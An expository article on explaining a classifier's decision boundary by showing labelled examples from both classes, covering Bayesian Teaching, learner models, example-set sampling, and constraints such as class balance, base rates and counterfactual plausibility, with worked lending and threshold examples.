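# Explaining a classifier's decision boundary with labelled examples from both sides

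## What does it mean to explain a boundary with labelled examples?

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, an x-ray or a loan application, and returns one label from a fixed list. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its output switches from one label to another. One way to explain a classifier is to show a person a few inputs from both sides of the boundary, with the labels the classifier gives them, and let the person infer where the boundary lies. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021) describe this idea in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* as part of a larger theory of explanation. It belongs to explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to the people who build them, work with them or are affected by their decisions.

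Credit decisions show why someone might want a boundary explained. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated the customer's credit standing as insufficient. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. It said that providing only the algorithm would not be intelligible enough. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell the customer to what extent a change in the data would have led to a different result, which is information about the decision boundary.

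### A small lending model

For example, a lender's classifier might approve a loan when x1 + 2·x2 exceeds 13, where x1 is the applicant's years in a job and x2 is their savings in thousands. It rejects an applicant with two years and three thousand, written (2,3), who scores 2 + 6 = 8. It approves an applicant at (4,7), who scores 4 + 14 = 18. This classifier is the target model, meaning the one to be explained, and the person who wants the explanation cannot see the formula.

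Models of this type are linear classifiers. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) defines one by a list of weights w and an offset b. The label depends on the sign of w·x + b, and the boundary is the set of inputs where w·x + b = 0. The lender's weights are 1 and 2 and its offset is −13, so its boundary is the line x1 + 2·x2 = 13. This line runs through (3,5) and (5,4) and separates the rejected half of the plane from the approved half. With more than two features, the boundary is a plane or a hyperplane, which still splits the input space in two.

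A neural network's boundary is rarely a straight line, so it needs a more general definition. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) defines an input as lying on the boundary between two labels if other inputs arbitrarily close to it get the other label. An applicant who scores exactly 13 is on the boundary by this definition, because the lending model rejects them but would approve them if they had one more coin in savings. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) instead defines the boundary as the inputs where at least two labels tie for the highest predicted probability. If a network's probabilities vary continuously with the input, two labels also tie at any point where the label flips, so the choice between the definitions seldom matters in practice. The lending model outputs no probabilities, so only the first definition applies to it as it stands.

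Explaining a model's boundary gives information that its accuracy does not. Lee and colleagues point out that two models can have similar accuracy but very differently shaped boundaries, because a test set samples the space of inputs only sparsely. For example, a rival lender might ignore employment and approve anyone with more than five thousand in savings. It would give (2,3) and (4,7) the same labels as the target model, but it would reject (8,4), an applicant with eight years of steady employment whom the target model approves with a score of 16.

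### The model's label and the right label

*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) distinguishes the label a model assigns to an example from the true label, which is the objectively correct one and often comes from human experts. When the two differ, the model has misclassified the input. Some inputs have no true label, either because the experts disagree or because the input could not occur in reality.

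A labelled example here means an input together with the label the target model gives it, whether or not that label is correct. For a loan, the true label might be whether the applicant would repay. Suppose the target model rejects (2,3), an applicant who would have repaid every month. The model has made a mistake, but an explanation of the model must still label (2,3) "rejected", because the reader is trying to learn what the model does. Labelling it "would repay" would teach the reader something about borrowers but mislead them about the model. The true label can also be printed next to the model's label, and a reader who sees both may learn where the model is wrong.

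How much the true label matters depends on the reader's purpose. Yang, Folke and Shafto assume that an auditor already has access to the truth and needs only to predict the system's behaviour accurately. Someone who works alongside the system may be less accurate than it is, so they also need the explanation to bring them closer to the right answer about the case.

### Two meanings of "pair"

"Pair" is ambiguous in this literature. Yang, Folke and Shafto use "data-label pair" to mean a single input and its label, such as (2,3) and "rejected". Other researchers use "pair" to mean two inputs with opposite labels. In *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, Keane and Smyth (2020) describe an 80 kg man who is over the driving limit after drinking six units of alcohol in one hour on an empty stomach. They pair him with a man who is under the limit and differs only in having taken an hour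 and a half over the same drinks. In *ABLE*, Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) construct "adversarial pairs", each made up of two artificial inputs that lie just on either side of the boundary.

A labelled example is one input with its label. A two-sided set is any small set of labelled examples with members of both classes. A bracketing pair is two labelled examples that lie close together and have opposite labels, such as (4,4), which scores 12 and fails, and (4,5), which scores 14 and passes. The applicants (2,3) and (4,7) form a two-sided set but not a bracketing pair, because they are too far apart to locate the boundary precisely.

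### Why approvals alone are not enough

Suppose a reader knows that the lender adds the years to twice the savings, but doesn't know the cut-off, t. If the model approves (4,7), which scores 18, t must be below 18. Further approvals can lower this ceiling, to 15 with (5,5) and to 14 with (4,5). But no number of approvals can set a floor, since a lender with a cut-off of 10 would have approved all three people, and so would a lender that approves everybody. If the model rejects (2,3), which scores 8, t must be at least 8. Together with the approval of (4,7), this confines t to the range from 8 up to 18. Rejections alone would set a floor but no ceiling.

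The point also holds for curved boundaries. Any unbroken path through the space of inputs from a rejected applicant to an approved one must cross the boundary, because the label has to switch somewhere along it. A path between two approved applicants may never meet the boundary. Examples from both sides do not show where along the path the crossing lies or which way the boundary runs from there. A reader who does not know the lender's recipe could therefore see (2,3) and (4,7) and still settle on the savings-only rival.

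Programs that imitate a classifier, called surrogate models, run into the same difficulty. A common technique, LIME, explains a single prediction by making random variations of the input, collecting the classifier's labels for them, and fitting a simple linear model to the results. Khadka and colleagues object that when the input is far from the boundary, all the variations may fall on one side of it, and the surrogate then learns from an incomplete view. *Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off* (2025) defines the geometric margin of an input as its distance from the boundary. Any other input closer to it than the margin must have the same label. For the applicant at (4,7) in the lending model, the margin is 5/√5, or about 2.24, so the model would approve every variation within a distance of 2.

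It is less certain how far the argument applies to human readers. Someone who sees only approvals will probably assume from background knowledge that the lender also refuses some applicants. But they may be wrong about which applicants it refuses, and nothing in the examples would correct the mistake.

### The 2021 proposal

Yang, Folke and Shafto's theory, Bayesian Teaching, treats explanation as a kind of teaching. The explainer chooses examples (or other material) by how likely they are to lead a model of the reader to the intended conclusion. This conclusion, called the target inference, can be as narrow as the label of one image or as broad as the classifier's whole decision rule.

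Yang, Folke and Shafto discuss explaining a decision boundary when they consider how to fit the target inference to what a user needs. In their example, a doctor wants to know why an image classifier diagnosed a particular patient with cancer. They suggest that the explanation should expose the decision boundary around that patient's image. One way is to show masks, which cover parts of the image, and let the doctor see which masks flip the label from positive to negative. Another is to show data points from both sides of the boundary. The explanation is then a set of data-label pairs, restricted to sets that include both classes, and the target inference is the label that the classifier predicts for the patient's image. They do not say which design is better. They think that choosing between designs often requires user studies, and they report none in this passage.

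The aim is to explain the boundary, but in the formal set-up the target inference is the predicted label of one case. Suppose that case is an applicant with (5,5). A reader who has seen (2,3) rejected and (4,7) approved, and who guesses "approved", has reached the target inference. They would have guessed the same with any cut-off below 15 in mind. A set of examples can therefore fully meet the formal standard and still leave the reader quite wrong about where the boundary lies.

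*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) calls a method local if it explains one specific decision and global if it gives insight into how the model behaves in general. The doctor's question is local. Yang, Folke and Shafto also imagine a chief radiologist who must decide which images the classifier can handle alone and which ones a human should see. The chief radiologist needs to know the whole boundary, especially where it differs from the true one. For this they propose a two-level problem. The lower level explains the boundary around individual cases, and the upper level picks cases whose local boundaries together cover the overall one. Someone would then have to model how a reader combines the local boundaries. That is easy with the lender's straight line, since its slope is the same everywhere. With a boundary that bends, a reader could understand each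 piece and still combine them wrongly.

Yang, Folke and Shafto cite one earlier work for the idea of enforcing both classes, their own group's *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021). That study explains a neural network that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in x-ray images. Each explanation contains four images from the training data: a true positive, a true negative, a false positive and a false negative. "Positive" and "negative" refer to the network's output, so the two positives come from the side of the boundary where it predicts a pneumothorax, and the two negatives from the side where it predicts none. The participants, mostly radiology residents, saw both the correct diagnosis and the network's diagnosis for each example.

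The study by Folke and colleagues is an instance of the proposal. They built their sets around right and wrong answers, and as a result the sets covered both sides of the boundary, but they did not require the examples to lie near it.

### Other explanations by example, and feature attributions

Explaining by example is a much older practice, and the interest in boundaries is not new either. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) credits work from 2004 by Doyle and co-workers with showing that examples near a class boundary often give more insight than those closest to the case in question. The survey by Poché and colleagues sorts examples by what they have to do with that case and with the boundary:

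- Similar examples are the nearest ones to the case.
- A counterfactual is the nearest example to which the model gives a different label, and a semi-factual is the farthest one to which it still gives the same label.
- Prototypes are typical members of a class or of the whole dataset.
- Influential instances are the training cases that did most to shape the model, and so to bend its boundary.

Definitions of a counterfactual vary a little. Freiesleben defines it as the shortest step across the boundary, whether or not a real case lies there. For the applicant at (2,3), that step leads just past (3,5), which means one more year in the job and two thousand more in savings. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) uses the nearest training case with a different label, which guarantees a realistic example. A two-sided set can include any of these kinds, as long as both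 labels appear. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) describes a similar practice among common-law lawyers, who argue from precedent by citing cases with similar outcomes as well as similar cases that came out differently.

A feature attribution scores each feature of the input for its part in the prediction, without using other cases. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, explains that one way to get these scores for a linear model is to multiply each feature's value by its weight. The applicant (4,7) then gets 4 for employment and 14 for savings, but the cut-off of 13 cannot be worked out from these scores alone. For an image, the features are usually pixels, and a heat map of their scores is called a saliency map.

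## How can a few examples be chosen so that a person infers the boundary?

A lender with a thousand past applications can form almost half a million pairs of labelled examples, and most would do little to help a reader locate the boundary. Bayesian Teaching ranks the possible sets with a program called the learner model, which computes how strongly a person would believe the target inference after seeing each set.

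### The equation and its parts

Let D be a set of labelled examples and T the target inference. The probability of showing D is

P_teacher(D | T) = P_learner(T | D) × P_prior(D) / Σ P_learner(T | D′) × P_prior(D′)

where the sum Σ runs over every candidate set D′. This sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the same for every set, so the chance of showing D is proportional to P_learner(T | D) × P_prior(D).

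Yang and Shafto (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, gave an earlier version of the equation, in which D could be any subset of the target model's training data. They call explanation the inverse of modelling. Training goes from data to a conclusion, whereas a teacher starts with the conclusion and looks for a few data points that would lead someone to it.

Yang, Folke and Shafto divide the process into four components. Two are the explanation, D, and the target inference, T, which can be something inside the classifier, such as its parameters. The learner model, P_learner(T | D), represents the reader. The teacher model, P_teacher(D | T), is the rule for selecting an explanation. The other three components determine this rule once someone has chosen a pool of candidate sets and a prior over that pool. The pool can exclude sets with too many images to take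 in, and the prior can favour sets that are simpler or easier to produce.

### An example with ten thresholds

Suppose a classifier gives applicants whole-number scores from 0 to 10 and approves everyone above some threshold. The reader knows this and considers the ten thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5 equally likely. The true threshold is 6.5, and the examples should lead the reader to infer it.

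The learner model rules out any threshold that conflicts with an example and treats the remaining ones as equally likely. After {6 no, 7 yes}, only 6.5 remains, so P_learner is 1. After {5 no, 8 yes}, the thresholds 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5 remain, so P_learner is 1/3. After {2 no, 9 yes}, seven thresholds remain, so P_learner is 1/7. These three values add up to about 1.476. If the three sets make up the pool and the prior is flat, dividing each value by this total gives probabilities of 0.68, 0.23 and 0.10 for showing the sets.

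Which pair of examples is best can depend on what the reader needs to infer. If the reader only has to predict the label of an applicant who scores 7, {5 no, 8 yes} leads to the right answer with probability 2/3, because two of the three remaining thresholds are below 7. With {2 no, 9 yes}, the probability rises slightly to 5/7. The wider pair explains this label better, although it leaves more uncertainty about the threshold. An explainer who wants readers to learn the boundary should choose the examples that make them most likely to infer the correct threshold.

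### Why the learner model matters most

If the prior is flat, the ranking of candidate sets depends only on the learner model. Folke and colleagues used a flat prior over the allowed sets in their pneumothorax study. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) did the same in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, a study of how people predict an image classifier.

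A different learner model can also change which examples are good. A reader might give each new score the label of the closest example they have seen, which places the threshold halfway between the two examples. Both {6 no, 7 yes} and {5 no, 8 yes} place it at 6.5, while {2 no, 9 yes} places it at 5.5. The equation now gives the first two sets a probability of 0.5 each and the last one zero. {3 no, 10 yes} would also work, although its examples are farther apart, because its midpoint is 6.5.

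Whether examples should be near the boundary depends on how people reason from them. A reader who rules out thresholds that the examples contradict needs examples close to the boundary. If the reader instead gives each new case the label of the closest example, the two examples, one from each side, can be any distance from the boundary as long as they are equally far from it.

### Learner models in use

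Yang, Vong and colleagues built their learner model from ResNet-50, a neural network that classifies photographs. They kept the layers that turn a photograph into numerical features and replaced the last layer with a small probabilistic classifier called probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA). Participants saw two example photographs from each of two categories and predicted which category the target model would choose for a new photograph.

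For each category, the PLDA classifier averages the features of the two examples. It moves this average partway towards the overall centre, because two examples are weak evidence, and places a bell curve around the result. The probability of a label is the height of its curve at the new photograph, divided by the sum of both curves' heights there.

With a single feature, and as much variation between categories as within them, examples at 2 and 4 put the centre of the first label's curve at 2, and examples at −1 and −2 put the centre of the second label's curve at −1. A photograph at 1 then gets the first label with probability 0.75. If the explainer replaces the examples at 2 and 4 with examples at 4 and 5, the centre of the first curve moves to 3 and the probability falls to 0.5.

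Folke and colleagues built their learner model from part of the target model, an x-ray classifier called AlbuNet. AlbuNet first estimates the probability that each pixel shows a pneumothorax, and a final stage then checks whether enough pixels have a high enough probability. The researchers rewrote this stage as two gradual thresholds with four adjustable numbers. The target model gets these numbers from the whole training set, while the learner model gets them from only the four x-rays in the explanation. The learner model therefore computes the same pixel probabilities as AlbuNet and has to learn only how to classify an x-ray from them.

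In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag model a person learning when to rely on an AI system. The simulated person starts with their own rule, such as relying on the AI whenever they are likely to be wrong themselves. Each teaching example has a radius, and the person applies the example's lesson to any new case within it. If several examples are close enough, the person takes a weighted vote in which more similar examples count for more. For a case outside every radius, the person uses their original rule. The model is based on cognitive science research suggesting that people make complex decisions by recalling similar past experiences.

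In *Teaching Classification Boundaries to Humans*, Basu and Christensen used a coverage model, which models how much of the task a person has mastered so far. They tested it on 54 people learning two artificial classification tasks. The gains were greatest when they combined the coverage model with ordering the examples from easier to harder. The Bayesian Teaching equation doesn't order examples, because it scores a set as a whole.

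### The objection that people are none of these

One objection is that people don't reason like any of these programs. The PLDA learner represents photographs using features that a neural network extracted from a very large collection, which a human reader can't access. The x-ray learner gets AlbuNet's estimate for every pixel. Folke and colleagues reduced this gap by showing their participants heat maps of the same estimates, but the participants still had to judge them by eye.

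The x-ray learner is also far more confident than a person would be. Folke and colleagues accepted only sets that brought it within one millionth of certainty about the target label. A radiologist is unlikely to be that sure of a classifier's next answer after seeing four x-rays.

Yang, Folke and Shafto agree that an inaccurate learner model produces unreliable and confusing explanations. But they argue that every method of explanation has a learner model, even if its designers never mention it, and that researchers can test the model once it is explicit. They compare this to unit testing in software, where programmers check one function at a time, though they say each test of an explanation has to be a user study. Researchers would show people a wide range of explanations, including some that the learner model predicts will mislead them, and compare its predictions with their answers. Engineers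 and doctors might need different learner models, while the target inference and the type of explanation stay the same.

The paper proposes a similar test for the target inference. Researchers could ask people to predict the classifier's label for three images, using sets of two, three or four examples. If the same image is the hardest to predict with every set size, researchers can assess the target separately from the examples. If the order of difficulty changes, they need to test the two together. The paper calls the components only "semi-independent" and acknowledges that researchers rarely evaluate them individually.

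Yang, Vong and colleagues tested their learner model with 419 participants, who saw sets of examples that the model had rated from helpful to misleading. When the target model had classified a photograph correctly, participants were more likely to predict the target model's label if the learner model had rated the examples as more helpful. When the target model was wrong, the ratings had no detectable relationship with participants' predictions.

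The researchers are too generous in concluding that their approach is well calibrated to human users. Their learner model failed on the classifier's errors, which are the cases an auditor looking for mistakes needs it to handle. A likely reason is that the model gives both categories the same probability before it sees the examples, whereas people start out expecting the classifier to agree with them, a tendency called belief projection. Someone who can see that a photograph shows a barn will not treat "barn" and "flagpole" as equally likely answers. Including this expectation in the model's starting beliefs could improve it, but until someone does so, the researchers' conclusion is not justified for the classifier's errors.

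### What errors in the learner model cost

*Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) works out which errors about a learner harm teaching most. Its learner keeps a score for each possible rule and multiplies it by 1 − η whenever an example contradicts the rule, where η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The ten-threshold learner has a learning rate of 1, because it eliminates a threshold after a single contradiction.

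Suppose the real reader has a learning rate of 0.5, perhaps because they suspect that some labels are misprints. After {6 no, 7 yes}, the threshold 6.5 keeps its score of 1, and each of the other nine has a score of 0.5. The reader's belief in 6.5 is then 1/5.5, or 0.18, but the explainer expected 1. The explainer has still picked the best of the three sets, since the other two would give 0.15 and 0.12. However, the explainer would stop after one pair, and this reader would need to see that pair seven times before their belief passed 0.9.

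Devidze and colleagues proved that a mistake about the reader's starting beliefs does limited harm. If the explainer's estimate of each starting belief is within 20% of the true value, the reader's final error is at most 1.5 times the intended level. But a mistake of any size about the learning rate can, in some teaching problems, leave the reader with a final error of at least one half, which is no better than guessing between two labels. In their simulations, such errors came mainly from stopping at the wrong point. They suggest checking the reader's progress during teaching, which would also help with the reader who learns at half speed.

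Mozannar and colleagues found something similar with their very different learner. They gave simulated people 30 teaching examples and measured how far their accuracy fell short of the best possible:

| What the selection program got wrong | Shortfall in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.4 |
| The person's starting rule | 6.9 |
| How widely the person applies each lesson | 9.7 |
| How accurate the person is on their own | 13.5 |

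The shortfall without any teaching was 16.7 points. A mistake about the starting rule did little harm, as in the proofs by Devidze and colleagues. Both results come from simulated learners, so they show how sensitive the methods are to particular errors, but not which errors researchers make about real people.

### Showing the best set or drawing one at random

Once the explainer has a probability for each set of examples, they can either always show the most probable set or draw one at random in proportion to its probability. Always choosing the best set is the usual approach in machine teaching, a neighbouring field that looks for the best training examples for a given learner. Yang, Folke and Shafto warn that this approach can repeatedly produce poor explanations if the learner model is wrong. They think drawing sets at random can do better on average in that case.

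The ten thresholds illustrate the trade-off. Suppose the reader can't tell a 6 from a 7, as might happen if the examples were two very similar x-rays. They learn nothing from the best set, {6 no, 7 yes}, so an explainer who always shows it leaves their belief in 6.5 at 0.10. They still learn from the other two sets as expected, so an explainer who draws from all three sets in proportion raises their average belief to 0.16. But for a reader who can tell 6 from 7, the best set gives a belief of 1, while drawing at random gives an average of 0.77.

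In this example, drawing at random gains 0.06 if the learner model is wrong and loses 0.23 if the model is right, so it does better on average only if the model is wrong more than about four times in five. It is safer in that it doesn't give every reader the same useless explanation, and a reader who asks for another may get a better one. It also produces data on example sets of differing quality, which researchers need to test the learner model.

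A larger pool can increase the loss. In the example, a rejected score can be paired with an approved one in 28 ways. If all 28 pairs are in the pool and the prior is flat, the chance of showing {6 no, 7 yes} drops from 0.68 to 0.15. Each of the weaker pairs is less likely than this one, but together they account for the remaining 0.85.

A compromise is to raise the learner model's probabilities to a power before normalising them. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) includes such a power and describes it as controlling how greedy the selection is. In the pool of 28, squaring the probabilities brings the chance of showing the best pair back up to 0.40. The higher the power, the closer the selection comes to always showing the best set.

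Wang and colleagues also studied what happens when a reader considers why the explainer picked these examples and the explainer anticipates this. They proved that if both sides carry this reasoning through to the end, small mismatches between their assumptions only slightly change what the explainer should show. Bayesian Teaching takes only one step of this reasoning, so the proof does not cover the equation it uses. Wang and colleagues say that such shortcuts are often far from optimal and much more sensitive to errors about the other party. Drawing examples at random reduces the risk from a bad learner model, but the explainer still needs a good one.

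### Too many sets to check

The equation's denominator sums over every candidate set, which is easy with 28 pairs but impractical with most real datasets. A thousand past loan applications contain about 41 billion sets of four. Yang, Vong and colleagues had about 100 billion candidate sets for each photograph they wanted to explain.

Their solution was to sample the candidate sets at random. They took 1,000 random pairs of images from each of the two categories and combined them into a million sets, about one in every 100,000 candidates. Folke and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets for each x-ray. An explainer can then run the learner model on every sampled set and pick the best one, which doesn't require the denominator. To draw a set in proportion to its probability instead, the explainer can replace the full sum in the denominator with a sum over the sampled sets.

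Sampling candidate sets may miss the best ones. If one candidate in 1,000 is excellent, a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly include some excellent sets. If only one in 100,000 is excellent, there is about a 90% chance that the sample will include none. The explainer would not detect this, because it compares only the sets in the sample.

Both studies accepted any set of examples that passed a cut-off instead of searching for the single best set. This makes a random sample much more likely to be sufficient. But the cut-off applied to the label of one case, so a set could pass without determining the boundary.

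A more efficient method is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which changes the set slightly at each step and spends more time on more probable sets. But Yang and Shafto note on a poster for their 2017 paper that the good sets tend to form many separate clusters. A search that moves in small steps can therefore get stuck near one cluster and never reach a better one. Yang, Vong and colleagues suggest genetic algorithms as another option, since these combine parts of different sets to find new candidates.

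### From local boundaries to the whole boundary

Yang, Folke and Shafto's two-level scheme for the chief radiologist uses the equation twice. At the lower level, D is a set of labelled examples and T is the boundary around one case. At the upper level, D is a set of those local boundaries and T is the overall boundary. The upper level uses a second learner model, which describes how people combine the local boundaries.

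Suppose the threshold for a loan is 2.5 for loans of up to 50 thousand, then rises steadily to 6.5 at 100 thousand. At the lower level, the explainer finds a pair of examples that bracket the threshold for one loan size. At the upper level, they choose which loan sizes to include.

If readers join the local thresholds with straight lines and see only the smallest and largest loans, they would expect a threshold of 4.5 at 50 thousand, where it is actually 2.5. Adding a pair of examples at 50 thousand corrects the whole curve. If readers instead apply the threshold of the closest loan size they have seen, then even with all three sizes they would expect 2.5 for a loan of 70 thousand, where the true threshold is 4.1. They would need more examples from the sloping part of the curve.

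The scheme also multiplies the amount of computation, since every candidate case needs its own search. With 1,000 candidate cases and 10,000 random sets for each, the learner model would run 10 million times before the upper level could begin.

Yang, Folke and Shafto propose this scheme but do not build it. Mozannar and colleagues built a system with a similar structure, although it teaches people when to rely on an AI system rather than where a classifier's labels change. It divides the cases into local regions, each centred on a teaching example, and has an explicit rule for combining them. It adds one example at a time, choosing the example and region radius that most reduce the simulated person's errors. If all cases within each region call for the same decision, this method achieves at least 63% of the improvement possible with the best set of examples of the same size.

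The system shows a person how far a region extends by displaying two further cases near its edge that call for opposite decisions. It also lists words typical of the region and asks the person to write down the lesson. In a trial with 50 online workers, 25 stated the intended lessons correctly. Another 14 described the wrong kind of pattern or made the lesson too broad or too narrow, for example by writing that the AI was good at questions about people when it was good at questions about musicians.

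## What do constraints on the sampled examples change?

The explainer decides which sets of examples are eligible before the learner model rates any of them. Rules such as "include both classes" or "show at most four x-rays" affect what readers can conclude, and readers may not know about those rules.

### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint removes sets from the candidate pool, so the explainer never shows them, however high their score under the learner model. A soft constraint keeps them in the pool but lowers their prior, which a high score can still offset. In *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Yang, Folke and Shafto give examples of both. A hard constraint might allow only saliency maps that stay within the lungs of an x-ray, while a soft constraint might give shallow decision trees a higher prior than deep ones. They say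 that either the pool or the prior can enforce the rule that both classes appear, although a prior can only guarantee it by giving sets from a single class a weight of zero.

For the classifier with ten possible thresholds and a true threshold of 6.5, suppose the target inference is only that a score of 8 gets a "yes". The pool contains {7 yes, 10 yes}, {6 no, 7 yes} and {2 no, 9 yes}, and the learner model gives the target inference probabilities of 1, 1 and 6/7 after these sets, respectively. With a flat prior, the explainer shows the one-sided set, {7 yes, 10 yes}, 35% of the time. A hard constraint against one-sided sets reduces this to zero. A soft constraint that gives the one-sided set a tenth of the weight of the others reduces it to 5%.

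Soft constraints don't always work. In the studies of x-rays and photographs, the researchers accepted any set of examples that passed a cut-off on the learner model's probability. This test doesn't use the prior, so a soft constraint would have had no effect unless they had also built it into their random sampling.

### Why both classes are needed, and why they may not be enough

After either {7 yes, 10 yes} or {6 no, 7 yes}, the reader is certain that 8 gets a "yes". But the first set leaves seven possible thresholds, from 0.5 to 6.5, so the true one has a probability of only 1/7, compared with 1 after the second set. The two sets score equally under the learner model because the target inference is only about the label of 8, not the threshold. Requiring examples from both classes breaks the tie by ruling out the first set.

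The constraint would hardly matter if the target inference were the threshold itself. One-sided pairs give the true threshold a probability of at most 1/4, reached by {5 no, 6 no}, so {6 no, 7 yes} would already score higher under the learner model. The constraint compensates for a target inference that is narrower than what the reader wants to know.

Including both classes doesn't always make a set of examples more informative. {0 no, 7 yes} leaves the same seven possible thresholds as {7 yes, 10 yes}, because the reader already knew that the threshold was above 0. {2 no, 9 yes} also gives the true threshold a probability of 1/7, and it leaves the reader less sure how a score of 8 is classified than {7 yes, 10 yes} does. {0 no, 10 yes} rules out no thresholds.

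Adding a limit on the distance between the two scores helps much more. Of the 55 pairs of different scores from 0 to 10, 28 include both classes, and only six of those have scores at most three apart. Even the worst of the six gives the true threshold a probability of 1/3.

### Equal numbers and base rates

Many explainers go further and show equal numbers from each class. This makes a large difference when the target model rarely gives one of the labels. Suppose a fraud detector flags 5% of transactions. If the explainer draws four transactions at random, there is an 81% chance that none is flagged and a 1.4% chance that exactly two are. Requiring two of each guarantees that the reader sees two flagged transactions.

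Showing equal numbers of flagged and unflagged transactions hides the base rate, meaning how often the detector flags anything. A reader who takes the four examples as typical will think the detector flags half of all transactions, when it actually flags 5%.

This can also distort predictions about new cases. The learner model built on PLDA starts by giving both labels equal weight. If a new transaction fits the flagged examples three times as well as the unflagged ones, the model gives "flagged" a probability of 0.75. With starting weights of 5% for "flagged" and 95% for "unflagged", the probability would be 0.14. Someone who knew exactly where the boundary was would not need the base rate, but a few examples often leave its location uncertain.

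The simplest remedy is to print the base rate beside the examples. Yang, Folke and Shafto cite research showing that people interpret natural frequencies, such as "5 in every 100 transactions", more accurately than conditional probabilities, especially when a grid of icons illustrates the frequencies.

Showing equal numbers of examples from each side can also make a prediction look arbitrary. Dodge (2022), in *Position*, argues against explaining decisions with similar training cases. He says that if only half of the nearby cases have the predicted label, they are weak evidence for the prediction. A balanced set around one case always has this even split, even when the target model is very confident, so the reader needs to know that the explainer fixed the proportions.

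Dodge also describes explanations that contradict the prediction. In an earlier study of predictions about reoffending, he and his colleagues found that for 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of the people with identical features had the predicted outcome. Those examples were labelled with each person's actual outcome. If they had been labelled by the target model instead, people with identical features would all have had the same label, so this contradiction could not have arisen.

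### Evidence on balance

In *EXPLAN*, Rasouli and Yu measured class balance in the samples used to train a surrogate model. Like LIME, their method fits the surrogate to artificial cases, but the surrogate is a decision tree. The method starts with 3,000 random cases and changes some of their features to match the case being explained. It then selects a cluster of at least 250 nearby cases from each class. If one class is still smaller, the method adds new points on the lines between neighbouring members of that class.

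The tests used data about income, credit and reoffending, in which the larger class made up 70% to 76% of cases. The balance of the samples averaged 0.995, where 1 means equal numbers from each class. Two other methods that explain predictions with rules, LORE and Anchor, averaged 0.972 and 0.659.

EXPLAN's trees scored between 0.99 and 1 for agreement with the target model on the case in question, compared with 0.84 to 0.94 for LIME. The gap was often much larger on the artificial cases around it. For a neural network trained on the credit data, EXPLAN scored 0.98 and LIME 0.04. Rasouli and Yu attribute LIME's low scores mainly to class imbalance.

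Their experiment doesn't establish this, because EXPLAN also generates its cases differently and fits a tree where LIME fits a linear model, and Rasouli and Yu never remove the balancing step on its own. Anchor had the least balanced samples of the three rule-based methods, but its rules classified nearby real cases more precisely than EXPLAN's in eight of nine comparisons. Anchor searches for rules that reach a chosen level of precision. Balance probably helps a learner that fits one model to the whole sample, but EXPLAN wasn't tested with human readers, and the thousand or so cases it used for each prediction are too many for a person to read.

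### Closeness and the number of differing features

Closeness can mean that the examples are close to each other or that they are close to the case in question. The examples in the pair {6 no, 7 yes} are close to each other, and they reveal the threshold whichever case the reader asks about. Examples close to the case show how the target model treats similar inputs, but requiring them can conflict with the both-classes constraint. Dodge points out that a case far from the boundary tends to have neighbours with only one label. In the lending model, every applicant within 2.24 of (4,7) is also approved. An explainer can look farther away for a rejected applicant, or show a bracketing pair elsewhere and rely on the reader to relate it to (4,7).

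Examples close to the boundary don't show what ordinary cases look like. A radiologist who saw only borderline x-rays might learn nothing about which x-rays the network confidently classifies as showing a collapsed lung.

Distances can also mislead when features are missing. Dodge gives a car insurance example in which two drivers may have similar driving histories but differ in how much they drink. This objection is weaker when the aim is to explain the target model, since the model can't respond to a feature it never receives. It matters more if readers see fewer features than the model uses. For example, the lending model rejects (2,5) and approves (4,5), but a reader who saw only the applicants' savings would see two identical applicants with opposite labels.

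Another constraint limits how many features differ between the examples. The lending model rejects (2,5), who scores 12, and approves (2,6), who scores 14. Since only their savings differ, the reader can tell that savings caused the change. However, the pair doesn't show whether employment matters, because the rival lender, who looks only at savings, would also reject the first applicant and approve the second. Adding (4,5), whom the lending model approves and the rival rejects, shows that employment matters too.

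A counterfactual that changes few features can require a very large change in them. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a 25-year-old who earns €25,000. The counterfactual that changes the fewest features keeps their income the same and raises their age to 70. The closest counterfactual, after rescaling both features, raises their age to 35 and their income to €65,000.

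### Plausibility and connection to real cases

If the explainer generates artificial examples, some may not resemble any real case. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) propose that a counterfactual should be "justified", meaning that a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case and the model gives the same label all along the path. This rules out counterfactuals in isolated regions where the training data doesn't support the model's label.

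They tested for such pockets on small tabular datasets. For each test case, they searched the area out to the nearest correctly classified training case with a different label. They filled this area with random points, kept those with that label, and linked any within a short step of each other. If a group of linked points didn't connect to any suitable training case, even after a wider search, they counted its members as unjustified.

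Between 29% and 81% of the test cases, depending on the dataset and classifier, had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. Laugel and colleagues then tried three methods of generating counterfactuals on cases where more than a quarter of the nearby ones were unjustified. Between 63% and 100% of the generated counterfactuals were justified. A method that looked for the closest counterfactual did no better than one that looked for a confident prediction, and did slightly worse on three of the five tests. The researchers conclude that gaining connectedness can mean giving up some closeness.

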